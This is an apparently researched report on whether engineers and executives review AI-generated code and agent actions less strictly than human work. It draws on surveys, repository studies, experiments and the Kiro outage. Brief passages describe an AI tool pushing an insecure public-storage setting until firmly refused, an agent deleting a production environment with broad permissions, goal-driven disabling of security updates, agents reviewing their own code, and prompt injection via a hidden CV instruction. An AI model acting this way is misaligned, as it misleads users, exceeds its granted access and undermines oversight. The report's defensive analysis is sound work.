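# Do experienced engineers and executives apply weaker safeguards to AI tools, and why?

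## What would count as a lower standard for AI tools?

A large language model (LLM) is a system trained on text that produces text or code on request, and it can answer the same request differently each time. Many programmers now use coding agents, which are LLMs connected to tools that let them edit files and run commands by themselves. Experienced engineers and executives often say they distrust the output of these systems, yet many seem to accept it with fewer safeguards than they would demand elsewhere. A safeguard here means any check or limit meant to keep an error from causing harm.

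Whether that amounts to a lower standard depends on the comparison. *Incident 1442* in the AI Incident Database links an outage in December 2025 to reports that engineers had let an AI tool make changes. Amazon said that the cause was a misconfigured access role and that this could have done the same damage with any tool.

### How a code change reaches users

Suppose an engineer at an online shop has to fix the code that calculates refunds, because customers who bought at a discount are being refunded the full price. She edits a copy of the code on her own computer, where a mistake can't harm anyone. Then she runs automated tests, which are small programs that feed the code known cases and compare the results with the right answers. For example, a €50 coat sold at 20% off should bring a refund of €40. Tests cover only the cases somebody thought of, so if nobody wrote one for orders paid partly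 with a gift card, an error in those refunds could be a silent defect, meaning one that passes the automatic checks and shows only on closer inspection.

Next she opens a pull request, a proposed change that its author submits for review before merging it into the shared codebase. At Google, which requires review for almost every change, the author uploads the change with a description, can run automated checks on it, and sends it to one or more colleagues. The author revises it in response to their comments until a reviewer marks it "looks good to me", meaning that the code does what the author claims and that other engineers can understand it. An owner of that part of the codebase must also approve, and so must someone whom Google has qualified to judge style in the programming language. Authors with the right standing can give these last two approvals themselves, but they always need a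 colleague's approval as well. Microsoft's *Reviewer Guidance* asks reviewers to read every line changed and leaves routine points to linters, programs that flag style slips and common mistakes.

The shop tries the new code in a test environment, a copy of the system with no real customers or money in it, before releasing it to production, the live system. Other safeguards limit what anyone can do in production. Least privilege gives each person or program only the access the task needs, so the engineer's account can read the order database but not delete it. A second person has to approve a few dangerous actions, such as erasing records, at the time they are taken. If these safeguards fail, the shop can roll back to the previous version of the code and restore lost data from backups, though neither step recovers money already paid out.

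Google calls code review one element of a "defense-in-depth" and says it therefore need not be perfect. A missing safeguard is hard to judge without knowing what other safeguards are in place. Review practices also vary considerably. Google says its reviews are more thorough than those at most companies, and code review is far from universal. A firm that never reviewed its employees' code does not lower its standard by skipping review of an LLM's code, though skipping it may be unwise in both cases.

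### What LLMs and coding agents change

One difference is that an AI tool's output can vary. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand cyber security agencies, warns that agents may act differently on prompts that look identical. The reasons include randomness in the model, differences in the surrounding text and changes in the environment. This matters less when an LLM writes code, because the resulting refund calculation, for example, is ordinary software, and a test of it means as much as a test of a colleague's code. But a good result from the LLM last week is weaker evidence about today's request than it would be with a pocket calculator. When the LLM itself runs inside the product, for instance to answer customers' refund emails, the variation affects customers directly, and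 tests before release can only sample it.

There is often no specification to test against either. A compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, follows a written definition of the language, so an engineer can establish whether its output is right. No such document exists for the request "fix the refunds". Eisele (2026) argues in *Code Review After Code Gets Cheap* that development with agents needs enough specification to make correctness checkable. As an example of what a loose goal can lead to, the Australian Signals Directorate describes an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and might disable security updates because they require restarts. People give colleagues vague instructions too, but a colleague usually knows how the shop handles gift cards or whom to ask.

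AI tools also differ in their ability to act. An LLM in a chat window can only propose actions, while a coding agent runs commands, commonly with the permissions of the person who started it. If an engineer can delete the orders database, an agent with her permissions can too. The usual safeguard is a permission prompt, which requires a person to approve an action before the agent runs it. Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, requests authorization before any action by default, and users configure which actions it may take, according to the company's statement in CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*. An auto-approve setting lets an agent act without a prompt for each action.

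The engineer might also tell the agent in her request never to touch the live database, but that is a weak safeguard. Koul, Moss and colleagues (2026), in *The VibeSec Reckoning*, describe how an AI tool recommended that their team at the consultancy Thoughtworks make a storage area public, which could have exposed unreleased brand material. When challenged, the tool replied that every company does this, and it offered a secure alternative only after a firm refusal. They distinguish an instruction, which a model may misread or ignore, from a gate in the development process that blocks unsafe code whatever the model produces. Removing the account's permission to delete the database is a dependable limit of this second kind.

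### Model output as untrusted input

Security engineers have long treated anything that enters a program from outside as untrusted until the program has checked it. A visitor can type a database command into a box meant for a name, so a well-built website never executes what is in the box. OWASP, a group that publishes guidance on software security, has a paper on LLMs, and *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* extends the rule to them, advising readers to "treat the model as any other user". In one of its scenarios, a customer asks a chat feature for a query that deletes every table in a database, and the tables are deleted if nothing checks the query before it reaches the database.

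The rule has a technical basis. Writing for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that an LLM does not separate instructions from data. It predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. A job applicant can therefore hide a sentence in a CV that tells the recruiter's LLM to approve the candidate, and the LLM may comply. David C doubts that anyone will ever fully remove this weakness, and emphasizes conventional limits on what the system can do once someone has misled it.

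Red Hat, a software company, applies the same rule to programming. It treats AI-generated code as "untrusted input until validated" and still requires code review, testing and security scans, whether a person or an AI wrote the code. For agents, the Australian Signals Directorate adds that a person should approve high-impact or hard-to-reverse actions, and that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions those are.

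This stated standard, meaning the checking that people say AI output needs, is demanding. Few companies treat a colleague's pull request as they would a stranger's input. An engineer who accepts the principle but checks an LLM's code only as much as a trusted colleague's falls below her own standard, even though she is no less strict with machines than with people.

### Words for relying on a tool

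OWASP distinguishes the technical fault of passing AI output along unchecked from overreliance, where people depend too much on that output being right. Psychologists have more precise terms for overreliance.

Automation complacency is reduced monitoring of an automated system that has been working well. An engineer who read every line of an agent's first ten changes but only glances at the fiftieth may be showing it, even if the fiftieth is correct. Automation bias is following an automated recommendation instead of looking for evidence oneself. If the agent reports that a refund error is in the tax code and the engineer looks nowhere else, she has relied on the report instead of diagnosing the error herself.

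The fluency heuristic is the tendency to judge something truer or better because it is easy to take in. Clear variable names and a well-written explanation can make a refund calculation look correct, even though neither affects whether the customer gets €40 or €50.

Calibrated reliance means matching how much one relies on a tool to how reliable it is on the task at hand, which allows for less checking where the tool is reliable. Judging whether a drop in checking reflects complacency therefore requires knowing how often the tool errs on that kind of task and how serious those errors are.

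### Three comparisons

The most familiar meaning of "lower standard" is that AI output gets a lighter review than human work, for example if an LLM's change to the refund code is checked less carefully than a colleague's change of similar size and difficulty. Part of the comparison is how many people have seen the change. Two people, the author and the reviewer, have seen a colleague's change by the time it merges, but only one has seen the LLM's change if the engineer who prompted the agent is the only person to read it.

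A lower standard could also mean giving an LLM wider access or a shorter trial than engineers would give conventional software, such as the scripts, database tools and compilers they already use. Amazon's reply about its outage is relevant to this comparison, because if a badly configured role is equally dangerous with any tool, the lapse may be an ordinary one that happened to involve AI.

The last comparison is between what people do and what they say is needed. In a survey by the software company Sonar, for example, 96% of developers said they did not fully trust AI code to work correctly, but only 48% said they always checked it before committing it. Often there is no settled rule to compare practice with. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by a vendor of AI code review, in which only 14%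 said that their organizations had clearly defined and consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code. A gap between what people say and do also doesn't by itself show that they hold AI to a lower standard, because they break their own rules about human code as well.

### Equal risk, and safeguards that replace others

Engineers and executives apply a double standard if they use fewer safeguards for AI tools than for other work that is equally risky. Risk depends on how likely an error is, how much harm it would do and how hard it would be to undo. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends classifying agents' actions on the same grounds. An engineer might read every line of a colleague's refund code but not read an AI-written script that draws one chart for one meeting. That isn't a double standard, because the script is less risky. But if an LLM makes more mistakes than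 a colleague when writing refund code, giving both the same review leaves a shop less protected when the LLM writes it.

A missing safeguard doesn't always make the whole set weaker. *Compensating controls*, from the US standards agency NIST, defines these as measures that an organization uses in place of the prescribed ones and that provide "equivalent or comparable protection". Anthropic makes a similar claim for the team behind its coding agent, Claude Code. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes a process in which the agent runs the tests before anyone opens a pull request, and a second agent reviews the change without seeing the first agent's history. Automated tests and separate AI reviews for bugs and for security can each block the merge. A classifier then sets the number of human approvals required, from zero to two depending on risk, though changes to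 some parts of the code always need human approval. Employees use the new version before the public does, and the team can switch features off or revert them quickly.

Between June and September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, and the share the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. That is decent evidence that the replacement catches the errors people notice. Revert rates reveal little about defects that go unnoticed, though, and the figures come from the company that sells the tool. Still, the team replaced one set of safeguards with another and monitored the results, which is very different from turning on auto-approve because the prompts are tiresome, without adding another safeguard. Many workplaces probably fall between these two cases. In the survey that Kerner reports, 47% of respondents said their organizations rely on AI agents to review the code those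 agents wrote. This replaces human review, rather than dropping it, only to the extent that the agents find the errors a human reviewer would have found.

The same behaviour can meet one standard and fall short of another. In the refund example, the engineer asks an agent to correct the code, sees the tests pass, skims the 200 changed lines and merges them. She skims colleagues' changes of that size too, so she holds the LLM to no lower standard than people. She would also skim the output of a conventional code generator, which fills in repetitive code from fixed templates. Google's guide for reviewers says they may sometimes scan generated code, but not a function that a human wrote. But a template gives the same result every time and an LLM does not, so treating them equally gives her less protection with the LLM. If she told her manager last month that somebody must read every line an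 LLM writes, she has also broken her own rule.

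## What do practitioners say about how they check AI output?

In surveys, many developers say they distrust AI-written code, but they check it inconsistently. Reviewers also say they are stricter with AI code than with a colleague's. These findings are compatible, because people can set a stricter standard for reviewing AI code and then fail to meet it.

### Distrust and incomplete checking

In Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report*, the source of the gap mentioned earlier, 96% of developers did not fully trust AI code, but only 48% always checked it before committing it (recording the change in the project's version history). Sonar surveyed 1,149 people in technology roles, all of whom wrote code or managed developers and had used AI at work within the previous year. According to Okuneva's *The AI trust gap*, an article on Sonar's site, 61% also agreed that AI often produces code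 that "looks correct but isn't reliable", and 38% said reviewing AI code takes more effort than reviewing a colleague's.

At most 4% of the developers fully trust AI code, but 52% don't always check it before committing it. So at least 48% sometimes commit AI code unchecked even though they don't fully trust it, and they make up almost all of those who don't always check.

It is unclear how serious this is. A developer who checks 19 changes out of 20 falls short of "always" checking, as does one who never checks. Anyone who expects even an occasional error does not fully trust the code. How much a skipped check matters also depends on what the code is for. Sonar found that 88% of developers use AI for prototypes and 58% for business-critical services. A developer who checks every line of a payment service but none of a throwaway demo would not count as always checking.

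The timing in the question matters too, because developers usually commit to their own copy of the code first and can still check a change before it merges. In the survey of engineers and engineering leaders that Kerner reports, 82% said developers manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. But those reviews may be shallow. In the same survey, 58% said they understand the intent of the code but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. Only 26% were very confident that they understand AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones.

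Sonar has a commercial interest in the low figure because it sells SonarQube, a tool that checks code automatically, and Okuneva uses the figure to argue for such tools. A question about "usually" checking would have given a higher number. The sponsor of the survey that Kerner reports also sells code review. These commercial interests don't make the answers false, but they make academic research on the subject more valuable.

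### The same reviewers on human and AI pull requests

*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, recruited through open-source projects and LinkedIn. Each respondent answered matched questions about pull requests by human developers and pull requests mostly generated by AI. Of the respondents, 58.2% had developed software for more than seven years, and 78.2% had reviewed at least ten AI pull requests.

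In a survey by Rahman and colleagues, 64.9% of respondents said they initially trust the correctness of AI pull requests less than that of human ones, 24.3% trusted both equally and 10.9% trusted the AI ones more. Asked how much evidence AI pull requests need before approval, 61.1% said more than human ones, 27.6% said about the same and 11.3% said less.

Respondents also said what they would typically do if one part of a change was probably correct but they could not verify it in the time available. In the refund example, the reviewer might not be able to confirm how the new code treats gift cards. For a human pull request, 19.4% said they would block approval until someone resolved the doubt, compared with 43.9% for an AI pull request.

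| Answer | Human pull requests | AI pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Low or very low initial trust | 6.7% | 40.2% |
| Main ground for approval: tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Main ground for approval: reviewer can reason through all critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| If doubt remains: approve and document it | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| If doubt remains: request specific evidence | 44.7% | 28.7% |
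| If doubt remains: block approval | 19.4% | 43.9% |

Reviewers were less likely to accept tests as the main ground for approving AI code than human code, but more likely to use tests to examine it. For difficult logic, 65.0% said they run or inspect tests for AI code, compared with 52.1% for human code. Rahman and colleagues explain that a test can help a reviewer investigate a change without being enough to justify approval. An AI-written test may repeat the mistake in the code. For example, if an agent writes refund code that wrongly ignores discounts, it might also write a test that checks for a €50 refund on a coat discounted from €50 to €40, and the test would pass.

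Reviewers reported checking AI code differently from human code, but not with more methods. On average, they chose 3.03 methods of verifying difficult logic in human code and 2.90 in AI code, a difference that could easily be due to chance. More of them would rewrite some of the logic themselves if it came from AI (20.5% against 11.1% for human code). Fewer would ask for clarification (50.0% against 70.9%), perhaps because the person who prompted the AI can't always explain the code. Experience made no clear difference to the trust gap, whether Rahman and colleagues measured experience in years of software development or of code review.

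The survey is good evidence of what reviewers say they require, though its design may exaggerate the contrast between human and AI code. The question about human code always came just before the same question about AI code, on the same page, which could prompt people to give different answers. Respondents also knew that the survey compared the two, and being stricter with AI may sound responsible. But they did not claim to be stricter about everything. Missing or weak tests would make 47.7% stop reviewing a human pull request and 46.9% stop reviewing an AI one.

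### Reading every line before running it

*Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (Latif, Raihan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 116 users of AI coding assistants in Bangladesh, mostly software engineers. A quarter said they thoroughly read every line of AI-generated code before running it. Another 44.8% read it but expect to miss subtle errors, and 30.2% skim it or run it immediately. To check the code, 73.3% run it and look at the output, 26.7% use unit tests, which test small pieces of code separately, and 20.7% use peer review.

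Running code before reading it can be reasonable when a developer uses her own computer and made-up orders, because it does little harm as long as she reads the code before it merges. But if a script deletes live orders, reading it afterwards is too late to prevent the damage.

All but one of the respondents (99.1%) had at least once accepted AI code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug. This is weak evidence of a double standard, since most programmers have probably accepted a bug from a colleague too, and the study has no matching figure for human code. Careful readers reported accepting buggy code less often, which is more informative. The rank correlation was −0.53, where 0 would mean no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. Latif and colleagues caution that general conscientiousness could explain part of the link, since both answers come from the same people.

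Sonar says in its summary that developers' relationship with AI varies with their years of experience, but it gives no numbers. In the Bangladesh study, about one in ten respondents with up to seven years of programming experience read every line, compared with 50.0% of those with 8 to 15 years and 53.3% of those with more. Only 41 respondents were in the two more experienced groups, so the size of the jump is uncertain. Still, this is evidence against the idea that experienced engineers are the least careful, even though about half of them did not read every line.

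Latif and colleagues also watched 14 developers build a small application, because people's accounts of their own checking can be unreliable. Some read every generated file before running anything, while others left the code unread and checked almost entirely by looking at the application on screen. One recent graduate accepted output he doubted because discarding it would waste the usage fees already spent on it, and he planned to fix any bugs later.

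### Trust on condition that the output is easy to verify

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, runs a much larger annual survey. ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) reports that the 2025 edition ran from 29 May to 23 June and drew 49,009 responses. In it, 84% of respondents used or planned to use AI tools, up from 76% a year earlier. The share who trusted the accuracy of AI output fell from 43% to 33% over the same year, according to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping*. Many developers were evidently willing to use AI tools without trusting their accuracy.

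Stack Overflow (2026) received 30,903 responses and reports that more than 87% of respondents have some level of trust in AI output, compared with 31% the year before. Much of the increase may come from a change in the possible answers, which now describe the conditions under which people trust AI. The 87% combines four of these answers. Of the 14,304 people who answered this question, 48.0% chose "I trust it when I can easily verify the output", which a developer who distrusted AI's accuracy in 2025 could choose without having changed her mind. Another 16.3% trust AI for many tasks but not for important work decisions, 16.3% trust it only for low-risk tasks, and 6.6% trust it for important decisions as well.

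The most popular answer describes a sensible policy, but it doesn't show whether practitioners follow it, since they may not check output even when it is easy to verify.

Developers also limit where they use AI. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67% of those who develop with AI use it to generate code in areas they know well, where they can more easily notice mistakes. Only 20% use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot production systems. Some of the others may not do that work, but for the rest, keeping AI away from live systems is a safeguard that questions about whether they read AI-generated code would not measure.

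The survey is large but not necessarily representative. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that respondents choose to take part and that Stack Overflow promotes the survey mainly through its own website, blog and email list. The survey's 2026 edition also stopped asking whether respondents were developers by profession, which makes comparisons with earlier years harder.

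### How a higher standard can go with incomplete checking

Suppose an engineer thinks she should closely read nine out of ten AI-written changes, but only five out of ten from colleagues. In practice she reads six of the AI changes and five of her colleagues'. She falls short of her own standard for AI, yet she still checks AI code more than human code. If she read only four of the AI changes, she would fall short of her standard and also check AI code less than human code.

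Sonar's results support a gap between developers' stated and practised standards for AI code. They don't show whether developers check AI code less than a colleague's, because they don't include how often the same developers check human code. Rahman and colleagues asked about both kinds of code, but they asked which methods reviewers use, not how often they use them. Testing whether people check AI code less requires evidence of behaviour, such as repository records or experiments that change only whether the code is labelled as AI-written or human-written.

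The surveys also asked about different roles. Rahman and colleagues asked people how they review pull requests, while Okuneva's 48% concerns code that developers are about to commit themselves. The same engineer might question every line of a colleague's AI pull request but commit her own agent's code unread, expecting a reviewer to catch any mistakes. She may also rely on reviewers for code she writes by hand, but she has at least thought that code through while writing it.

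A higher standard is also harder to meet. More than half of the reviewers in the matched survey approve AI code mainly when they can reason through all the critical cases themselves. That takes both time and understanding, and only about a quarter of the respondents in Kerner's article were very confident that they understand AI changes as well as they understand human ones. As review workloads grow, some reviewers will fall short of this standard even if they believe AI code deserves more care.

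Respondents may also overstate how careful they are. If developers exaggerate how often they check, fewer than 48% always do so, and practice falls further below the stated standard than Sonar's figures suggest. But if reviewers exaggerate their strictness towards AI, the higher standard that Rahman and colleagues found partly reflects how they see themselves rather than how they review. Anonymous questionnaires reduce the pressure to look good, but people can still misremember what they do.

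These surveys contain little about executives. Sonar's respondents included people who manage developers, and the survey in Kerner's article included engineering leaders, but the questions were about code. They don't cover how a chief executive checks an AI-written market analysis before presenting it to the board. For that kind of work, there may be no tests to run and no second reviewer.

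## Is AI-written code reviewed less closely than human-written code?

Project records and experiments give little evidence that reviewers go easier on code because an AI wrote it. In projects that handle both AI-written and human-written code, people take part in reviewing each about equally often. In experiments, an "AI" label either makes no clear difference or makes people somewhat stricter. Many AI-written changes still have no recorded human review, apparently mainly because of how projects organise their work.

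### Pull requests in the same repositories

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) compares how pull requests (proposed code changes) from coding agents and from people fared in review. It uses AIDev, a dataset of more than 932,000 pull requests from GitHub, a site where developers store and review code. The dataset identifies which pull requests came from agents and which from people. The study includes only repositories (shared codebases) with at least 100 stars, which are bookmarks from GitHub users, so most purely personal experiments should be absent.

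Of the 33,596 agent pull requests in these repositories, 61% had no recorded review, 23% had comments from AI reviewers only, and 16% had a comment from at least one person. Showing a double standard would require a matching figure for human code, so Duma and colleagues also looked at the repositories where they had both kinds of pull requests, 9,616 by agents and 5,574 by people. The table gives shares of all the pull requests in those repositories, calculated from their counts.

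| Recorded review | Agent pull requests | Human pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| AI reviewers only | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| People only | 5.7% | 16.5% |
| People and AI reviewers | 24.4% | 14.3% |
| Any human involvement | 30.1% | 30.8% |

Agent pull requests were slightly more likely to be reviewed than human ones, and people took part in reviews of both almost equally often. The clearest difference was in review by people alone, which was about three times as common for human code. When people reviewed an agent's code, an AI reviewer had usually commented too.

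"None" means nobody left a comment. A colleague who reads every line of the refund fix and approves it without comment leaves the same record as one who never opens it. This affects both columns, but not necessarily equally, since a reviewer may have less reason to write "nice work" to an agent.

People also wrote different kinds of comments on agent and human pull requests. Duma and colleagues sorted the human comments with text rules, which matched their manual labels for 96.5% of the 800 comments they checked. On agent pull requests, 26% of human comments were instructions to an AI agent, for example to fix a failed style check, compared with 2% on human pull requests. Their counts imply that where people took part, they left an average of 1.4 comments on an agent's pull request and 2.4 on a human's, excluding instructions to AI agents and commands to automated tools.

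That gap could mean that people review agents' code less deeply, or that they word their comments to agents differently. For example, a reviewer who notices that a refund fix ignores gift cards might explain the problem to a colleague but just tell an agent to correct it. The text rules classify the explanation as review and the order as an instruction, even though the reviewer caught the same error both times. They also classify "thanks" as review. So the number of comments is weak evidence of how carefully anyone read the code.

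### Longer conversations about AI code

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 278,790 review conversations, each a thread of comments on one block of changed lines, from 300 open-source GitHub projects between 2022 and November 2025. Threads started by a person were 11.8% longer on average when an agent had written the code, which at first seems to suggest that AI-written code is reviewed more closely. Threads about human-written code averaged 1.76 comments, so the difference is roughly one extra comment in every five threads.

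Longer review threads do not always mean closer scrutiny. In one example, a reviewer asked an agent to move some of its changes into a separate pull request. The agent agreed but later said it could not create pull requests, and the thread ran to 16 turns. The reviewer spent more effort than a competent colleague would have required, but much of it went into managing the agent.

Zhong and colleagues also found that 47.6% of the threads about human code led to a related change without any further exchange between a person and an AI, compared with 17.5% of those about agent code. These figures don't show that reviewers' comments on agent code were far less effective, because an agent's reply to a reviewer counts as a further exchange with an AI, while a human colleague's reply doesn't. Two thirds of the threads about agent code included a further exchange of this kind, and some of those led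 to changes later.

Reviewers asked agents fewer questions. Requests for clarification made up 31% of people's opening comments on human code and 17% of those on agent code. Reviewers proposed a change without asking anything or naming a weakness in 33% of comments on agent code and 12% of those on human code. These differences fit the instructions that Duma and colleagues counted, and the matched survey, in which fewer reviewers said they would ask for clarification about AI code. A question such as "why did you remove this check?" tests whether the author understood the problem. Such questions may be less useful when the author is an agent, but reviewers who stop asking them may learn less about the change.

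The two analyses are compatible because they measure different things. Duma and colleagues counted how many pull requests received any human comment, while Zhong and colleagues compared only blocks of code that a person had already commented on. Suppose people comment on 30 of 100 agent pull requests and 30 of 100 from colleagues, and the threads about the agents' code run slightly longer. Both findings would then hold, but neither would measure how carefully people read the other 70 in each group. People may also comment mainly on the agent code that looks most troublesome, which would lengthen those threads even if they gave the rest little attention.

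### Experiments that change only the label

Real pull requests by agents and people differ in many ways besides who wrote them. An experiment can remove those differences by showing people the same code with different author labels.

In the largest of these experiments, 447 software engineers at Microsoft each reviewed the same four pieces of code (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026, *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*). The researchers had planted bugs in three of them. For each engineer, they randomized whether the message accompanying a piece of code said that its author had used AI, and whether the author appeared to be a junior engineer (Level 1) or a very senior one (Principal).

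The AI label had no detectable effect on any outcome. Ratings of the author's competence were 0.03 lower with the label on a standardised scale (95% confidence interval −0.13 to +0.06). Cohen's d, which measures the difference in standard deviations, was −0.07; an effect of 0.2 is conventionally considered small. The label also had no detectable effect on the number of comments engineers left on the code, the closest measure here to scrutiny.

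Engineers did rate the same code 0.15 higher on the standardised scale when it seemed to come from a Principal engineer, and rated the author's competence 0.18 higher. This suggests the experiment could detect fairly small biases. But engineers didn't leave more comments on the supposedly junior author's code, so a lower opinion of code doesn't necessarily lead to closer checking.

Some engineers may have missed the AI label, which Butler and colleagues neither highlighted nor asked about afterwards. At least some noticed it. Engineers mentioned AI unprompted in 28 of 238 pieces of feedback on code with the label, compared with 7 of 236 on code without it.

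The result may not apply where AI is less familiar. Almost all the engineers (97.8%) used AI to generate code. Butler and colleagues contrast this with an experiment by Gai and colleagues at a large Chinese technology company where only 41% had adopted AI. Reviewers there rated engineers who had used AI as 9% less competent (d = −0.31). The penalty came from reviewers who had not adopted AI themselves (d = −0.46) and almost vanished among those who had (d = −0.02). If familiarity explains the difference, reviewers may become somewhat less suspicious of AI code as they start using AI, but this would lead them to treat it the same as human-written code rather than more leniently.

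Ratings don't show whether reviewers let errors through. Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, tested this more directly with 385 developers. Each developer reviewed a set of changes and decided whether to accept a proposed revision to the code, like those GitHub users can accept with one click. Across participants, the researchers varied whether the revision was correct, whether it was labeled as coming from a human or an AI, and whether the code was simple or complex.

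Reviewers accepted wrong revisions significantly more often when the code was complex (at the 5% level). There was no statistically significant evidence that the label affected their decisions or changed the effect of complexity. With one revision per participant, the experiment could have missed a small effect of the label, but it counts against a large one. It also measures the outcome that matters most, whether the reviewer stops a bad change.

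The finding about complexity suggests how AI code could pass review with more errors even if reviewers have no bias in its favour. If an agent's fix for a refund bug is more complicated than a colleague's, reviewers may miss more of its mistakes because it is harder to follow.

Two smaller experiments, both mostly or entirely with students, found that a machine label made people stricter or more careful. Huang, Leach and colleagues (2020) showed 37 computer science students 60 real pull requests, each with a photograph of a man, a photograph of a woman or a computer avatar as the supposed author. Two groups saw the same changes with different authors. The students lay in a brain scanner and had 25 seconds to accept or reject each change. They accepted changes less often when the supposed author was a machine, though Rahman and colleagues describe the association as small. The changes averaged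 fewer than three lines, and the machine was an automatic repair tool from before LLMs were common, so the task was very different from reviewing an agent's 200-line pull request.

In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 28 participants three small Java programs containing faulty code from GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, and told only half the participants where the code came from. The informed participants fixed 57.7% of the bugs on average, compared with 44.6% for the others (p = 0.04). They also reported more effort (6.4 against 5.6 on a workload questionnaire), and the eye tracker recorded about 23% more time with their gaze fixed on the screen.

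This is the only one of the four experiments in which the label clearly helped people deal with errors. But the sample was small, and all the participants knew their task was to validate and repair the code. The label may have helped them know what kinds of error to look for, as well as making them more suspicious.

None of the four experiments found that an AI label made reviewers more lenient. The two larger ones found no clear effect, and in the two small ones reviewers accepted code labelled as AI-written less often or repaired it better. However, the researchers asked everyone to examine the code, so experiments like these can't measure how often engineers at work merge changes without examining them.

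### Other differences between AI and human pull requests

Repository records do capture changes that people merged without comment, but AI-written and human-written changes differ in more than who wrote them. For example, some repositories contain hobby projects or demonstrations, where light review may be sensible. If agents do more of their work in such projects, AI code will seem less closely reviewed even if each project treats all code alike. Comparing pull requests within the same repositories removes most of this problem, but an important project can also contain a folder of examples where nobody worries much about errors.

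Agents and people may also do different jobs. If a team gives an agent spelling corrections and routine updates while an experienced colleague rewrites the payment code, less review of the agent's work would reflect lower risk. The team might instead give agents large, tedious changes that deserve more review than they get. AIDev includes human pull requests chosen to resemble the agents' ones, which should help, but Duma and colleagues did not control for size or complexity when comparing the two groups, so equal human involvement may not mean that both were held to the same standard.

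The comparison by Zhong and colleagues has similar weaknesses. It compares 6,519 threads about agent code with 116,874 about human code, and the human threads go back to 2022, well before agents commonly opened pull requests. Some of the 11.8% difference could come from changes in how projects review code, or from which kinds of projects adopted agents first.

Another difficulty is that much AI-written code is submitted under a human's name. Zhong and colleagues counted code as AI-written only if a bot account opened the pull request. If an engineer has an agent write the refund fix and then submits it from her own account, the code counts as human-written. Agents opened the pull requests behind only 2.7% of the conversations, while Zhong and colleagues cite reports from Google and Microsoft that AI generates about 30% of their new code. Those companies don't represent open-source projects,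 but the gap suggests that the "human" category includes a good deal of AI-written code.

Duma and colleagues had the same problem. They searched the descriptions of supposedly human pull requests for names such as Copilot and Claude, and also searched for bot accounts. They removed 1,044 pull requests from the human group as a result. Neither search would detect a developer who used AI without mentioning it.

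Reviewers can't always recognise such code either. In the experiment by Tang and colleagues, 11 of the 14 participants who had not been told about Copilot said they did not realise that an LLM had written the code. Reviewers who don't know this can't apply the extra strictness that many say AI code deserves. Undisclosed AI use therefore makes the two groups in the records look more alike than they are and could hide a difference in either direction.

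### Who reads the code before it merges

Recorded review varies much more between repositories than between human and AI authors. In repositories with both human and agent pull requests, 29% of agent pull requests had no recorded review. In the other repositories, counts from Duma and colleagues imply that 74% had none. Agents wrote the code in both groups, so AI authorship alone can't explain the gap.

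One likely explanation is that many owners merge their own agents' work. On a project with one main developer, the owner might ask an agent for a change, look at the result and merge it. Nobody else is available to review it, and the owner has no reason to leave a written comment. She may have read every line, so this is not necessarily careless. It is also similar to how she worked before, when she merged her own code without review.

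In the shared repositories, AI reviewers were the only recorded reviewers for 41% of agent pull requests and 35% of human ones. It is uncertain how much protection AI review gives. Zhong and colleagues found that 85% to 87% of the conversations an AI reviewer started ended with no reply from anyone. Developers adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions from AI reviewers, compared with 56.5% of those from people. Some of the ignored suggestions were probably wrong or trivial, but developers may have ignored good ones too. AI reviewers are also not always independent of the author. In 94% of the 928 conversations where an AI reviewer commented first on an agent's code, the same agent was both author and reviewer.

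Equal review can also leave AI code with less human attention in total. In the shared repositories, about 70% of agent pull requests and 69% of human ones had no recorded human involvement in review. The author of handwritten code has at least thought it through, but an agent's change may have had no human reader. The records count pull request comments from the person who requested the agent's change as human involvement, although that person is not the independent second reader that a colleague's change would get.

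The evidence therefore suggests that AI code loses scrutiny mainly because of the workflow, not the label. The label appears to have almost no effect on reviewers, or to make them slightly more cautious. The workflow's effect could be much larger but is hard to measure. Little scrutiny is lost if everyone who uses an agent reads its code as carefully as an author would, but if none of them read it, then up to 70% of agent pull requests in the shared repositories, and up to 84% across all the repositories Duma and colleagues studied, had no human reader. The truth is probably in between, since the developers in Sonar's survey reported checking AI code unevenly.

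## Which ordinary safeguards were missing when AI agents did damage?

A coding agent that runs commands can delete a database without going through code review, so limited access, approval of dangerous actions, separate test environments and backups matter more than review does. At least one of these safeguards was missing in each of four well-known incidents between July 2025 and April 2026. Most of the gaps would also have been dangerous with a careless person, and only the Amazon case includes direct evidence that people normally faced a stricter rule than the agent did.

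### Amazon's Kiro outage, December 2025

Engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes with an operator's permissions and without the second person's approval that would normally be required, according to a Financial Times story summarised by The Decoder. Kiro deleted and recreated the environment, meaning the running software and settings that a service depends on, which caused a 13-hour interruption. Published accounts don't name the engineers or say how experienced they were. GeekWire reports that the Financial Times relied on four people familiar with the matter, and that a senior AWS employee called this outage and another one "small but entirely foreseeable".

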